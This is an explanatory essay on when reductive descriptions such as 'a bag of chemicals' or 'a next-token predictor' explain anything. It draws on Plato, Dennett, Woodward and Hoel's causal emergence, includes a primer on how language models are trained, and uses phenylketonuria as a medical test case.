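# Reductive descriptions of complex systems and when they are useful

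## What reductive descriptions are and the four claims they make

A reductive description describes a complex system by its parts, its simplest mechanism, the objective that shaped it, or the form of its output. Examples include "a person is a bag of chemicals" and "a language model just predicts the next word." Many such descriptions are true, but people use them for very different purposes. A pharmacologist may call the body a chemical system because she wants to know where a drug will act, while someone else may call love a chemical reaction to suggest that there is less to it than people in love believe. People were arguing about when a true description of this sort explains anything, and what follows from it, long before computers existed. They now have the same argument about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

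Plato's *Phaedo* contains an early example of a reductive description. In prison in Athens, shortly before he drinks poison, Socrates tells his friends that as a young man he heard someone read from a book by the philosopher Anaxagoras, who held that mind orders all things. Socrates got hold of the books, expecting to learn why things are arranged as they are, but found explanations by air, ether and water. He compares this to someone saying that Socrates does everything with intelligence, then explaining why he is sitting in prison by his bones, which are solid and jointed, and his sinews, which tighten and slacken to bend his legs. The same person might explain the conversation by voice, air and hearing. All of this would be true, but it would omit that the Athenians thought it better to condemn him, and that he thought it more just to stay and accept the penalty than to run away.

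The omission matters, Socrates says, because his bones and sinews would long ago have been in Megara or Boeotia if he had thought it better to flee. The same anatomy would have allowed him to stay in the cell or leave it, so someone who knew only the anatomy could not have said where to look for him. Plato accepts that Socrates could not have carried out his decision without bones and sinews, but he distinguishes a cause from the conditions it needs to act as a cause.

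This distinction has held up better than Plato's use of it. Socrates wanted the same kind of answer about the earth, that it lies where it does because that is the best place for it, and he scorned people who said that a whirlpool held it in place or that air supported it. Those theories were wrong, but they were the right kind of theory, and no astronomer now explains a planet's position by what is best. An account of parts and forces is the right kind of answer to why the earth stays where it is, even though it doesn't answer why Socrates stayed, so the passage cannot support a general complaint against physical explanation.

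### Four kinds of claim

A reductive description can mention parts, such as bones and sinews, but it doesn't have to. It can make any of four claims, and arguments about people and language models often go wrong because two speakers have different claims in mind. In the table, a token is the unit of text that a language model takes in and produces, usually a word or part of one.

| Claim | Its subject | Example for a person | Example for a language model |
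|---|---|---|---|
| Composition claim | what the system consists of | "a bag of chemicals" | "sand", for the silicon in the chips |
| Mechanism claim | the operations the system carries out | "neurons firing" | "matrix multiplication" |
| Objective claim | what selection or training rewarded in the process that produced the system | "a product of selection for offspring" | "a product of training to predict the next token" |
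| Output claim | the form of what the system emits | "one word after another" | "one token at a time" |

If you know that one of these claims is true, you still know little about the others. The chips that run a language model can also run a spreadsheet. Matrix multiplication is also used in weather forecasts and video games. Selection for flight produced feathered wings in birds and wings of stretched skin in bats, so a shared objective can lead to quite different machinery.

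The phrase "next-token predictor" causes confusion because it can express an output claim, an objective claim or a mechanism claim, and a speaker can switch between them without noticing. Even people who object to the phrase disagree about its meaning. *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), a blog post against casual dismissals of AI, grants that language models predict the next token "at a mechanical level" and compares the remark to calling the reader a wet bag of atoms. The comparison is fair in that both remarks are true and leave out nearly everything of interest. But calling someone a bag of atoms is a composition claim, unlike calling a model a next-token predictor. The machine can also be described at lower levels than prediction, in terms of its arithmetic, its circuits or the currents in them, although the post implies that prediction is the lowest.

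Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* takes the same phrase as an objective claim. On this reading, next-token prediction is the standard by which a learning algorithm adjusted the model's insides, and we can't infer from it what those insides came to look like. The essay compares this to evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, yet a person working on a maths problem is thinking about maths. The comparison shows that an objective does not determine a mechanism, but it is not evidence about which mechanism a given model has, which can only be found by looking inside the model.

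### Natural selection

The two objective claims in the table refer to real processes, and knowing how each process works helps in judging what follows from it.

Individuals of a species differ, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. When an inherited difference affects how many offspring an individual leaves, the variants that lead to more offspring become more common, and the effect compounds over generations. Suppose, for simplicity, that every offspring copies a single parent exactly, that one individual in a hundred carries a new variant, and that carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring than the rest. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation, so carriers make up half the population after about 48 generations. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, in *A Survival Machine*, traces the causal chain for a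 predator's claws. A genetic change alters the embryo's development and makes the claws sharper, so the animal catches more prey and more offspring carry the gene.

No step in that chain requires anyone to foresee the result. A critic complained in 1868 that Darwin's theory implied one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, agrees that Darwin proposed this, and finds a similar inversion in Alan Turing's work on computing machines.

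To say that selection "rewarded" offspring is therefore a figure of speech, meaning only that some variants left more copies than others. A claim about a person's objective is a claim about the history of her ancestors. Finding out whether she wants children, or behaves as though she did, requires observation. Dawkins calls the organism a "survival machine" for its genes, a vivid description of this history that is easy to misread as an account of motives. In a comment printed with Dawkins's essay, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis calls such ideas powerful and exciting, but complains that he spends much of his time arguing with people who think the ideas explain more than they do.

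### How a language model works

Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to build a language model's vocabulary of tokens. It repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates the method on the string abcababc. The most frequent pair is ab, so a new symbol, d, replaces it, giving dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, so another new symbol, e, replaces it, giving ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, but the vocabulary is larger. On large collections of internet text, the method turns an initial alphabet of roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

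The model is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. It converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, combines these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among thousands of alternatives.

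In pretraining, the first stage of training, the text already exists, so every prediction has a correct answer. The training program scores each prediction by its cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

If the network assigned the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats, where a nat is the unit used with the natural logarithm. If the probability was 0.05, the loss is 3.0 nats. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and a network that spread its probability evenly over ten thousand tokens would have a loss of 9.2 nats on every token.

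The loss uses logarithms because they turn products into sums. The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, given the tokens before it. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 have a joint probability of 0.025, and −ln 0.025 is 3.69, the sum of the two separate losses. Lowering the average loss therefore raises the probability of the training text as a whole. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes the changes, and moves on to more text. Nobody specifies the rules of grammar, the capitals of Europe, or how the network should arrive at its probabilities, but anything that helps lower the loss can end up in the weights.

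A trained network produces only probabilities, and a separate procedure chooses a token from them. This procedure can always take the most probable token, draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or draw only from a fixed number of the most probable tokens. It then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The output claim "one token at a time" describes this loop. It is not true of all text generators; diffusion models, which Baptista and colleagues also describe, work on an entire stretch of text at once. Within the loop, "prediction" loses part of its ordinary meaning, because there is no existing next token for the model to get right.

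A pretrained network continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, as a web page might. To make it a useful assistant, developers add post-training, in which they train the network on instructions paired with good responses, on people's preferences between rival answers, and on tasks whose results a program can check, such as sums or code. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set. The network still gives probabilities for the next token, but they are no longer shaped only by how well they match existing text. Astral Codex Ten reports an exchange in which the journalist Kelsey Piper cited these later stages as a way in which models are more than next-token predictors, and commenters replied that the stages are extra layers on top of a predictor. Whether post-training makes the label "next-token predictor" false depends on which of the four claims the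 label is meant to express.

### "Consists of" and "nothing but"

Reductive descriptions usually include a word or phrase such as "just", "only", "merely" or "nothing but". Saying that a person consists of molecules lists what the person is made of. Saying that a person is nothing but molecules may mean that the list is complete, with no soul or life force missing from it. It may also mean that there is nothing more to say about the person, so that talk of what the person believes or wants is false or pointless. The first claim does not imply the second, because a list of parts does not include how they are arranged or what the arrangement does.

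Donald MacKay, a British physicist who spent much of his career studying the brain, used the term "nothing-buttery" for the move from a complete inventory to a dismissal. His example was an electric advertising sign. An electrician can describe everything physical in the sign, including every bulb and wire, without mentioning what it advertises. The message is in the arrangement of lit bulbs, which the electrician's account covers in full, and is not an extra component he overlooked. A person finds the message by asking a different question about the same object.

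The small words can strongly influence even someone who has thought hard about them, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2002) shows in *Flesh and Machines*. He writes that people are "nothing more than a highly ordered collection of biomolecules". He describes every person he meets as a machine, a big bag of skin full of molecules that interact by knowable rules, and he can see his own children this way when he forces himself to. But he doesn't treat them this way. He loves them unconditionally, and he compares himself to a religious scientist who keeps two inconsistent sets of beliefs and acts on each in different circumstances.

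The beliefs may be consistent. They would conflict if being a machine ruled out whatever makes a child worth loving, but Brooks spends much of the same chapter arguing that it does not. He argues that people are machines and have emotions, so a machine can have emotions, and a robot might in principle have them too. If this argument is sound, describing his children as machines never implied that they lacked anything, and his beliefs do not conflict. The apparent conflict seems to come from the word "mere", which he uses freely.

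Brooks also argues in the opposite direction from people who dismiss language models, who usually start from a humble description of the system and conclude that it cannot think. He starts from an equally humble description of people, who plainly think and feel, and concludes that such descriptions rule out neither. This shows only that machines might think and feel, and Brooks accepts that limit, remarking that people treat the robots of his day more like dust mites than like dogs. Elsewhere he goes further than his premises allow, claiming that human beings differ in quantity but not in quality from Genghis, a walking robot he has presented to readers as a set of simple combined rules. That is a mechanism claim, and the fact that bodies consist of biomolecules does not support it, since biomolecules might be organised in that way or in some other. Deciding between them would require evidence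 about brains. In the same chapter, Brooks complains that Roger Penrose and David Chalmers offer no data for their theories of consciousness, and the same complaint applies to his claim about Genghis.

### Step by step or all at once

None of this is an argument against explaining wholes by their parts. Dawkins even says that reductionism simply is explanation, provided that it proceeds one level at a time. For example, one explains Microsoft Word by its procedures and subroutines, those by machine code, the machine code by the workings of the chips, and the chips by physics. He calls this hierarchical reductionism. The error is to leap from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom in one step and explain Word by the movement of electrons, or Shakespeare's poetry by nerve impulses. Dawkins calls that precipice reductionism. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett calls it greedy reductionism,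 because people skip whole layers of theory in their hurry to tie everything to the foundations. Dennett's standard example was the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, who hoped to explain human conduct by its history of reinforcement, without theories of what goes on in the mind.

The difference is clear when something breaks. If a word processor loses the footnotes whenever it saves a file, a programmer looks at the routine for saving, then perhaps at a subroutine inside it. A complete record of the electrons would also contain the fault, since the fault is physically there, but searching it could take her the rest of her life. Dawkins (1986) had already warned in *The Blind Watchmaker* against going directly to the smallest parts. A motorist who asks how a car works wants an explanation in terms of cylinders and sparking plugs, and one in terms of fundamental particles would be true but useless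 to him.

Hierarchical reductionism is a good remedy for composition and mechanism claims because they describe a system at some level in the hierarchy from wholes to parts. One can ask for the missing levels between "neurons firing" and a decision to stay in prison, or between matrix multiplication and a correct translation. An objective claim, such as "trained to predict the next token", describes how the weights came to have their values, so it has no place in that hierarchy, and tracing a model's answer down through its circuits will never lead to it. Someone who judges what the model is doing directly from its training objective has skipped the entire mechanism, much as Skinner explained behavior without reference to the mind.

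### An order of work

Suppose a language model has just added two long numbers correctly, and someone says, "It only predicts the next token, so it can't have worked that out." The speaker may mean that the model produced the answer one token at a time, that pretraining rewarded accurate prediction, or that the network retrieves familiar strings and does no arithmetic. These claims need separate treatment, and only the last is about how the model arrived at this answer.

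Whether a description is adequate also depends on the question it should answer. If someone asks why the digits appeared on the screen one after another, the output claim is a complete answer. If they ask how the model came to write fluent English, the pretraining objective is a large part of the answer. The speaker, however, raised a different question, which is whether the model calculated.

We can also ask what a description predicts. The output claim doesn't predict whether a sum will be right, since correct and incorrect totals both come out in tokens. Socrates' sinews likewise made it possible for him to stay in Athens but didn't explain why he stayed. The retrieval claim does make a testable prediction. If the network can only repeat sums from its training data, it should fail on long numbers that no one has added before.

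The last claim is the inference marked by the word "so". To get from "it emits one token at a time" to "it can't have worked that out", the speaker has to assume that nothing which delivers its answer piece by piece can have calculated it. That assumption is false, because a person can add two numbers in her head and then type the total one digit at a time.

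## How to choose the level of description that answers a question

How much detail a description of a system needs depends on what we want to know about the system. To find out whether someone added two numbers in her head, we would ask whether she carried a digit from one column to the next, not which muscles moved her fingers as she typed the total.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an example in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). A rigid board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A rigid cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch along each edge, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is geometrical. The peg is narrower than the square hole, but the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches, which is too wide for the round hole.

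One could instead list the positions and velocities of all the atoms in the peg and the board, and use the laws of physics to calculate every path the peg could take. This would give the right result, but Putnam thought it was either no explanation at all or a terrible one, because it buries the facts that matter, the sizes and the rigidity, among an enormous number that don't. Replacing a wooden peg with a steel one changes nearly every number in the calculation, but not the geometry or the result.

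But geometry isn't the best account of the peg for every purpose. Explaining why the peg keeps its shape when pushed requires describing the forces between its atoms, which the geometrical explanation leaves out because it assumes the peg is rigid.

### A cause of the right size

The philosopher Stephen Yablo described a simpler case in *Mental Causation* (1992). Suppose someone has trained a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that the scarlet colour caused the peck, or that the red colour did. The first answer is more detailed but seems worse, because it suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson target.

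Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect when it contains just enough for the effect. This requires two conditions. The effect would not have followed if the target had met some broader description but not the chosen one, and it would still have followed if the target had met the chosen description but not some narrower one. For a pigeon trained to peck at red targets, "red" meets both conditions, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a target of another colour but would have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet. "Scarlet" fails the first condition, because the pigeon would also have pecked at other shades of red. If the trainer had rewarded pecks only at scarlet, "scarlet" would be the proportional cause and "red" would be too broad.

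In *Explanatory autonomy*, the philosopher of science Woodward (2018) revises the idea of proportionality to answer its critics. He regards "scarlet caused the peck" as true, since changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking, but incomplete, since it omits that other reds would work too. Among the explanations that people can actually produce, he says, we should prefer the one that shows more fully what the effect depends on.

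Two of the objections Woodward answers come from *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016). One uses a description that allows only two colours, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this description matches the pecking perfectly and satisfies Woodward's earlier definition. Yet it is plainly worse than "red or not red". Woodward concedes the point, and his new definition compares rival descriptions. By that comparison, "red or not red" is better because it covers the colours the scarlet-and-cyan description omits.

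Her other objection is that if covering more of the ways to produce an effect makes a cause better, we should always prefer catch-all causes. A pigeon might also peck if someone tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, so "red target, or tickling, or stimulation" covers more of the ways to get a peck than "red target" does. Yet we learn very little from it about what happened on any given occasion. Woodward replies that the target, the tickling and the stimulation are separate causes, because an experimenter can change each one without changing the others. A blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling, and someone who has only the catch-all description cannot represent that difference.

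The reply is good, but it relies on knowledge that the principle doesn't provide. We must already know that red targets and tickling work by different routes, and Woodward says he has no general account of when to merge several causes into one. Proportionality helps us choose between candidate descriptions once we know a fair amount about the system, but it doesn't help us find those candidates.

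It also doesn't rule out detail. Woodward accepts that a table listing hundreds of shades, each marked "peck" or "no peck", would capture what the pecking depends on just as well as "red" does, and would differ only in being longer.

### Checking whether the detail matters

Woodward gives a test for when we can safely leave out detail. We take a particular outcome and a coarse fact that affects it, hold the coarse fact fixed, and vary the finer details in every way compatible with it. If the outcome never changes, the details are conditionally irrelevant to that outcome.

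When nothing is held fixed, the target's exact shade matters to whether the pigeon pecks, because a change from scarlet to blue stops the pecking. Once we know that the target is red, the shade makes no further difference. A gas works in nearly the same way. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and describing the position and velocity of each one takes six numbers. But if we hold the temperature, volume and quantity of air fixed, we can rearrange the molecules in almost any way without noticeably changing the pressure. Those three numbers can therefore replace more than 10²³ when we want to know the pressure. Woodward also says "almost", because a few very unusual arrangements would behave differently.

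The result of the test depends on which outcome we want to predict. If we want to know which way a speck of dust in the air will jump next, the individual molecules that hit it matter a lot, and we can use the temperature only to estimate how violent the jumps will be.

Often some of the lower-level details matter and others don't. The peg's rigidity matters, for example, but the grain of its wood doesn't. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's work, allows for such cases. There may also be no coarse description that passes. Woodward warns that an outcome can depend on so many details that nobody can explain it.

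A coarse explanation that passes the test is no worse than a detailed one for the outcome in question. Franklin-Hall and others have asked whether it would be better, even for someone who had a complete physical theory and could calculate anything. Woodward doesn't claim that it would be, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

### Different mechanisms behind one regularity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that sciences such as economics and psychology can have laws that do not reduce to those of physics, even though everything they study is physical. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People can pay with coins, banknotes, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque, and these have almost nothing physical in common.

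Reducing Gresham's law to physics, in the way philosophers then had in mind, requires a physical term that applies to exactly the same events as "monetary exchange". The only candidate is an open-ended list, such as "metal discs changing hands, or printed paper changing hands, or ink appearing on a cheque, or …". Physics has laws about mass and charge but none about the items on that list, so no physical law corresponds to Gresham's law, although every payment is a physical event. This is called the argument from multiple realisation because many different physical arrangements can realise, or amount to, the same higher-level state.

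Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist examines a thousand pieces of jade and finds them all green, but every piece happens to be jadeite. She has learned nothing about the colour of nephrite, so she has no good grounds for saying that jade in general is green. Kim thought that pain might be in the same position if it is one kind of state in human brains, another in reptiles and another in Martians. He argued that Fodor could not call the list of physical states unfit for scientific laws while treating "pain", which applies to exactly the same cases, as fit for them. Kim concluded that psychology might have to split into separate psychologies for humans, reptiles and so on, each of which could be reduced to the physiology of its own species.

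Kim is right that a shared name doesn't guarantee shared behaviour. But things with different make-ups do sometimes behave alike, and we can investigate whether they do, as Fodor pointed out in 1997. Woodward's test is therefore more demanding than multiple realisation. A coarse state is multiply realised if two different mechanisms can produce it, but the mechanism is conditionally irrelevant only if, given the coarse state, no variation in the mechanism changes the outcome.

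Whether "jade" is a specific enough description depends on the question. To predict what a carving will weigh, we need to know whether it is jadeite or nephrite, because jadeite is denser. But a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay the same for either. Similarly, bread has the same price whether the customer pays with coins or notes, but coins are much more likely to survive a fire in the till. We can't tell in advance from Fodor's argument or Kim's which generalisations will hold across mechanisms.

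### Knowing the laws of the parts

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that someone who knew those laws could work out from them what the world contains. Constructing the whole from its parts is a separate task from finding the laws that govern the parts, and it becomes harder as the number of parts grows.

One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, whose molecule is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes back and forth through the base tens of billions of times a second, so over any ordinary period it spends equal time on each side. This is to be expected, because the basic laws are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws but is much larger, and it stays either left-handed or right-handed. Living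 things make sugars of one hand only, and the basic laws don't determine which. Anderson thought that the same thing happens on a larger scale in crystals, magnets and superconductors, whose states are less symmetrical than the laws behind them, and that physicists needed new concepts at each stage to describe what they found.

Woodward gives an example of how wide the gap can be between knowing the relevant laws and having an explanation. Richard Feynman helped create quantum electrodynamics, the theory that describes how electrons behave. In the mid-1950s he said he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, in which some cold materials carry current without resistance. If superconductivity follows from the laws he had, then an explanation already existed in some sense, but John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for actually producing one.

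Anderson may be arguing only that people can't in practice get from the laws to the whole without ideas that the laws don't supply, or he may be making the stronger claim that the whole doesn't follow from the laws at all. Superconductivity supports only the weaker claim, because Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained it by how electrons behave inside a metal. Someone could therefore object that people need higher levels of description only because they can't do the calculations, and that a being who could do them would have no use for those levels.

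### Predicting everything and missing the pattern

Robert Nozick raised a similar objection with Daniel Dennett, who had proposed three ways to predict a system's behaviour. Dennett (1981) calls them stances in *True Believers*. From the physical stance, we predict from what the thing is made of and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

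The intentional stance rarely predicts exact movements, but it can rule out many possibilities. A chess player may have dozens of legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, and we can expect one of those. Dennett argues that the stance is useful only when it lets us predict something we couldn't easily have predicted without it. For example, we could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it wouldn't move and chose the belief and desire to fit.

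Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and work out the closing share prices days ahead, so they never need to suppose that anyone believes or wants anything. This seems to imply that beliefs exist only for observers with limited minds.

Dennett answers that the Martians would overlook something real. Suppose a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict the movements of his fingers on the dial and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But the market would have gone on in the same way if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if a different broker had placed it. Martians who only calculate what did happen would miss this.

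By Woodward's test, once we know that someone has placed an order for 500 shares, the finger movements used to place it are irrelevant to what the market does next. This would be true even for a Martian who could track those movements, so the objection about human limits fails here. The Martian would still have to learn about orders to know what the share price depends on.

Still, Dennett's story leaves open that the Martians could find the pattern from the physical stance. If they can calculate the effects of the movements that occurred, they can presumably calculate the effects of others, and after enough calculations they would find that a huge and varied set of movements has the same effect on the price. They would then have discovered what we call a stock order. Dennett also concludes, more broadly, that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional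 stance. He remarks that his earlier arguments for this convinced few people, and the stockbroker example doesn't add much to them. It shows that descriptions in terms of beliefs can track something real, but it doesn't show what a belief is.

### Does the coarse level do more causal work?

Some researchers make the bolder claim that the coarse description of a system can have more causal power than the fine one. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues call this causal emergence, and since 2013 they have developed a way to measure it. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Simon DeDeo, an information theorist who was not involved in the work, endorsed the idea, saying that desires and beliefs are real causes that a more fine-grained description would miss.

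Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, works through a system with just four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to state 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3. From state 4 it always stays in state 4. Hoel's measure, effective information, captures how much difference it makes to the next state which state we put the system in. We set the system to each state with some chosen probability, or weight, and compare what follows from that state with what follows on average:

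effective information = average over starting states s of Σ p(next | s) × log₂[ p(next | s) / p(next) ]

Here p(next | s) is the probability of a next state after we set the system to s, and p(next) is the average of that probability over all starting states, using the chosen weights.

Suppose we set the system to each of the four states a quarter of the time. Each state then also occurs a quarter of the time at the next step. Starting from state 1, 2 or 3, each of those three states has a 1/3 chance of coming next, compared with an average of 1/4, so each starting state contributes log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Starting from state 4, the chance of state 4 coming next is 1, compared with an average of 1/4, so state 4 contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average of the four contributions is about 0.81 bits.

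If we now group states 1, 2 and 3 into a coarse state, A, and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. When we set the system to A half the time and to B half the time, each state contributes log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The effective information is the average of these contributions, so it is also 1 bit, which is higher than for the fine description.

Hoel explains the gain by comparing the system to a noisy communication line. A sender who uses the four states as signals tries to convey two bits at each step, but the receiver can't tell the first three signals apart and makes many mistakes. If the sender uses A and B instead, each step conveys only one bit, but it always arrives correctly.

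But the two calculations also weight the states differently. State 4 got a quarter of the weight in the first and half in the second, because B is one of only two coarse states. We can check whether this matters by using the same weights at both levels. If state 4 gets half the weight in the fine description, and states 1, 2 and 3 get a sixth each, then every state contributes 1 bit. If A gets three-quarters of the weight in the coarse description and B gets a quarter, the result falls to 0.81 bits.

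| Weights | Four states | Two grouped states |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter on each of states 1 to 4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half on state 4, a sixth on each of the others | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The rise from 0.81 to 1 comes entirely from giving state 4 more weight. If the weights stay the same, grouping can never raise the score, in this example or any other, because it can only discard distinctions. A higher score at the coarse level must therefore come from new weights.

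Hoel acknowledges that moving to a coarse model can "warp" the distribution of interventions, and he sees this as the source of causal emergence. The dispute is over what it means. The computer scientist Aaronson criticised the theory in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* and stood by his criticism after Hoel sent him a response. In *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel attributed the criticism to a misunderstanding. However, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), which defends the theory, credits Aaronson with pointing out that overall effective information is not higher at the coarse level if the weights are the frequencies with which the system actually visits its states. It also reports that other measures of causation do show a gain under those conditions.

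Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) defends giving equal weight to the states at each level by arguing that nobody would judge how strongly a light switch controls a bulb by weighting "on" and "off" by the number of atoms in each. That seems right, but it is a reason to choose weights that suit the question rather than always making them equal. *Causal Geometry* (2020) gives a more plausible account, in which the measure tells us how well a description matches the interventions that someone can perform. Suppose one operator has four buttons, one for each state, and another has a lever with two positions, A and B. The second operator loses nothing by using the coarse description, but that doesn't mean that A and B affect the system more strongly than the four states do.

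In the 2025 paper, Hoel also acknowledges the criticism of equal weights and replaces effective information with two quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given that cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect would have occurred if one of the other possible causes had been present instead. Hoel averages each over all the transitions, adds the two averages and subtracts 1, so that a perfect score is 1. He also follows a series of coarser and coarser descriptions to see how much each step adds, rather than looking for a single best level.

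With equal weights on the four states, average sufficiency is 0.5 and average necessity is about 0.83, which gives a score of 0.33. The grouped system scores 1. Putting half the weight on state 4 raises the four-state score to 0.6 but leaves the grouped score at 1, so the objection about weights no longer removes the gain from grouping.

Another problem with the comparison is that the two scores measure different things. The fine score measures how reliably a state leads to one particular next state, such as state 2, while the coarse score measures only how reliably it leads to A, which is easier to predict. If we use both descriptions to predict only whether the next state will be A or B, each of the four states settles the answer with certainty, and the gain in sufficiency disappears. A gain in necessity remains, since state 1 was not needed to produce A when state 2 or 3 would have done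 as well. This is the same problem as with saying that scarlet caused the pigeon to peck. The new measure is useful because it puts a number on proportionality, but a full table of the four states would still contain everything in the grouped description.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes another correction, which also requires a coarse state to predict the underlying fine state to a set accuracy. "A" would do badly by this standard because it leaves three fine states equally likely. That is a defect only if someone needs to know which of the three the system is in.

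### When finer detail is needed

A coarse description works as long as the details it leaves out go on making no difference, and several things can change that.

When a system breaks, it stops doing what it was designed to do. Dennett held in the earlier *Intentional Systems* that malfunctions can be predicted only from the physical stance, except in devices designed to fail. To predict that an amplifier will overheat, an engineer has to know about its materials as well as its wiring diagram. Once part of it has melted, there may be no correct wiring diagram to draw. Dennett thinks something similar is true of people. When someone deceives himself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes, and we have to explain his behavior in other terms.

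A higher-level description can fail even when nothing is broken, if the conditions are strange enough. A working alarm clock may not ring on time if someone fills it with liquid helium, and Dennett advises going back to physics to predict what it will do. Putnam's geometrical explanation fails in the same way if the peg is made of ice and the room is warm, or if someone uses a large enough hammer. The explanation relies on the peg being rigid, which accurately summarizes how its atoms behave under gentle handling, but it doesn't include the conditions under which the peg would stop being rigid.

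Detail also matters when someone intends to act on the parts. The trainer who only wants the pigeon to peck can think of the colour simply as red. A researcher who wants to change how the pigeon responds to colour may need to know about the cells in its eye, just as a drug developer needs to know which molecules a drug will bind to.

The four-state system shows how such an intervention can ruin a perfect grouping. Suppose an engineer rewires only state 2, so that it always leads to state 4. Before the change, anyone who knew the system was in group A could be certain it would stay there. Now, if states 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, someone who knows only the group can predict just a one-in-three chance that the system will leave at the next step. Someone who knows the exact state can still predict with certainty whether it will leave.

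## Testing "a bag of chemicals" against medicine

"A bag of chemicals" describes sick and healthy people equally well, so it doesn't help a doctor decide what to do for a patient. It becomes useful when someone names a particular chemical and predicts how changing its amount will affect people. One such claim has saved thousands of children from severe disability, while another became famous on much weaker evidence.

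### A disability that a diet prevents

Phenylketonuria (PKU) is an inherited disease that affects about one newborn in 12,000. Protein in food contains the amino acid phenylalanine, and a liver enzyme normally converts what the body doesn't need into another amino acid, tyrosine. A child who inherits a faulty gene for this enzyme from both parents converts too little, so phenylalanine builds up in the blood and reaches the brain. According to *Psychiatric and Cognitive Aspects of Phenylketonuria*, the excess damages the insulation around nerve fibres (myelin) and the branches through which nerve cells receive signals, while both are still developing. Without treatment, most of these children grow up with an intellectual disability, and many have seizures.

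In 1951 doctors could not repair the enzyme, but they could reduce the amount of phenylalanine it had to process. Horst Bickel, Evelyn Hickmans and John Gerrard devised a diet low in phenylalanine for a girl called Sheila, after her mother persistently asked for help. Her condition improved on the diet and worsened after Bickel stopped it. Although this was only one child, the change in both directions was good evidence that phenylalanine was harming her.

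Babies with PKU seem normal at birth, so the diet has to start before anyone can see that something is wrong. In the 1960s Robert Guthrie developed a simple test for high phenylalanine in a newborn's blood, and many countries now screen for it. *Psychiatric and Cognitive Aspects of Phenylketonuria* describes a retrospective study of 121 patients by Gonzalez and colleagues. IQ was normal in 97.7 per cent of the patients diagnosed early, but in only 25 per cent of those diagnosed late. Of the late-diagnosed patients, 28.5 per cent were borderline and 46.3 per cent had an intellectual disability.

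The late group had fewer than thirty people, and the comparison may exaggerate the danger. Doctors often find a late case because the patient already has problems, so someone with undetected PKU and normal intelligence might never enter such a study. *Can untreated PKU patients escape from intellectual disability?* lists 59 published cases of people with an IQ of at least 80 despite very high phenylalanine and no treatment before the age of seven. At least 19 of them had other neurological, psychological or behavioural symptoms. High phenylalanine in the blood therefore makes disability likely but not certain.

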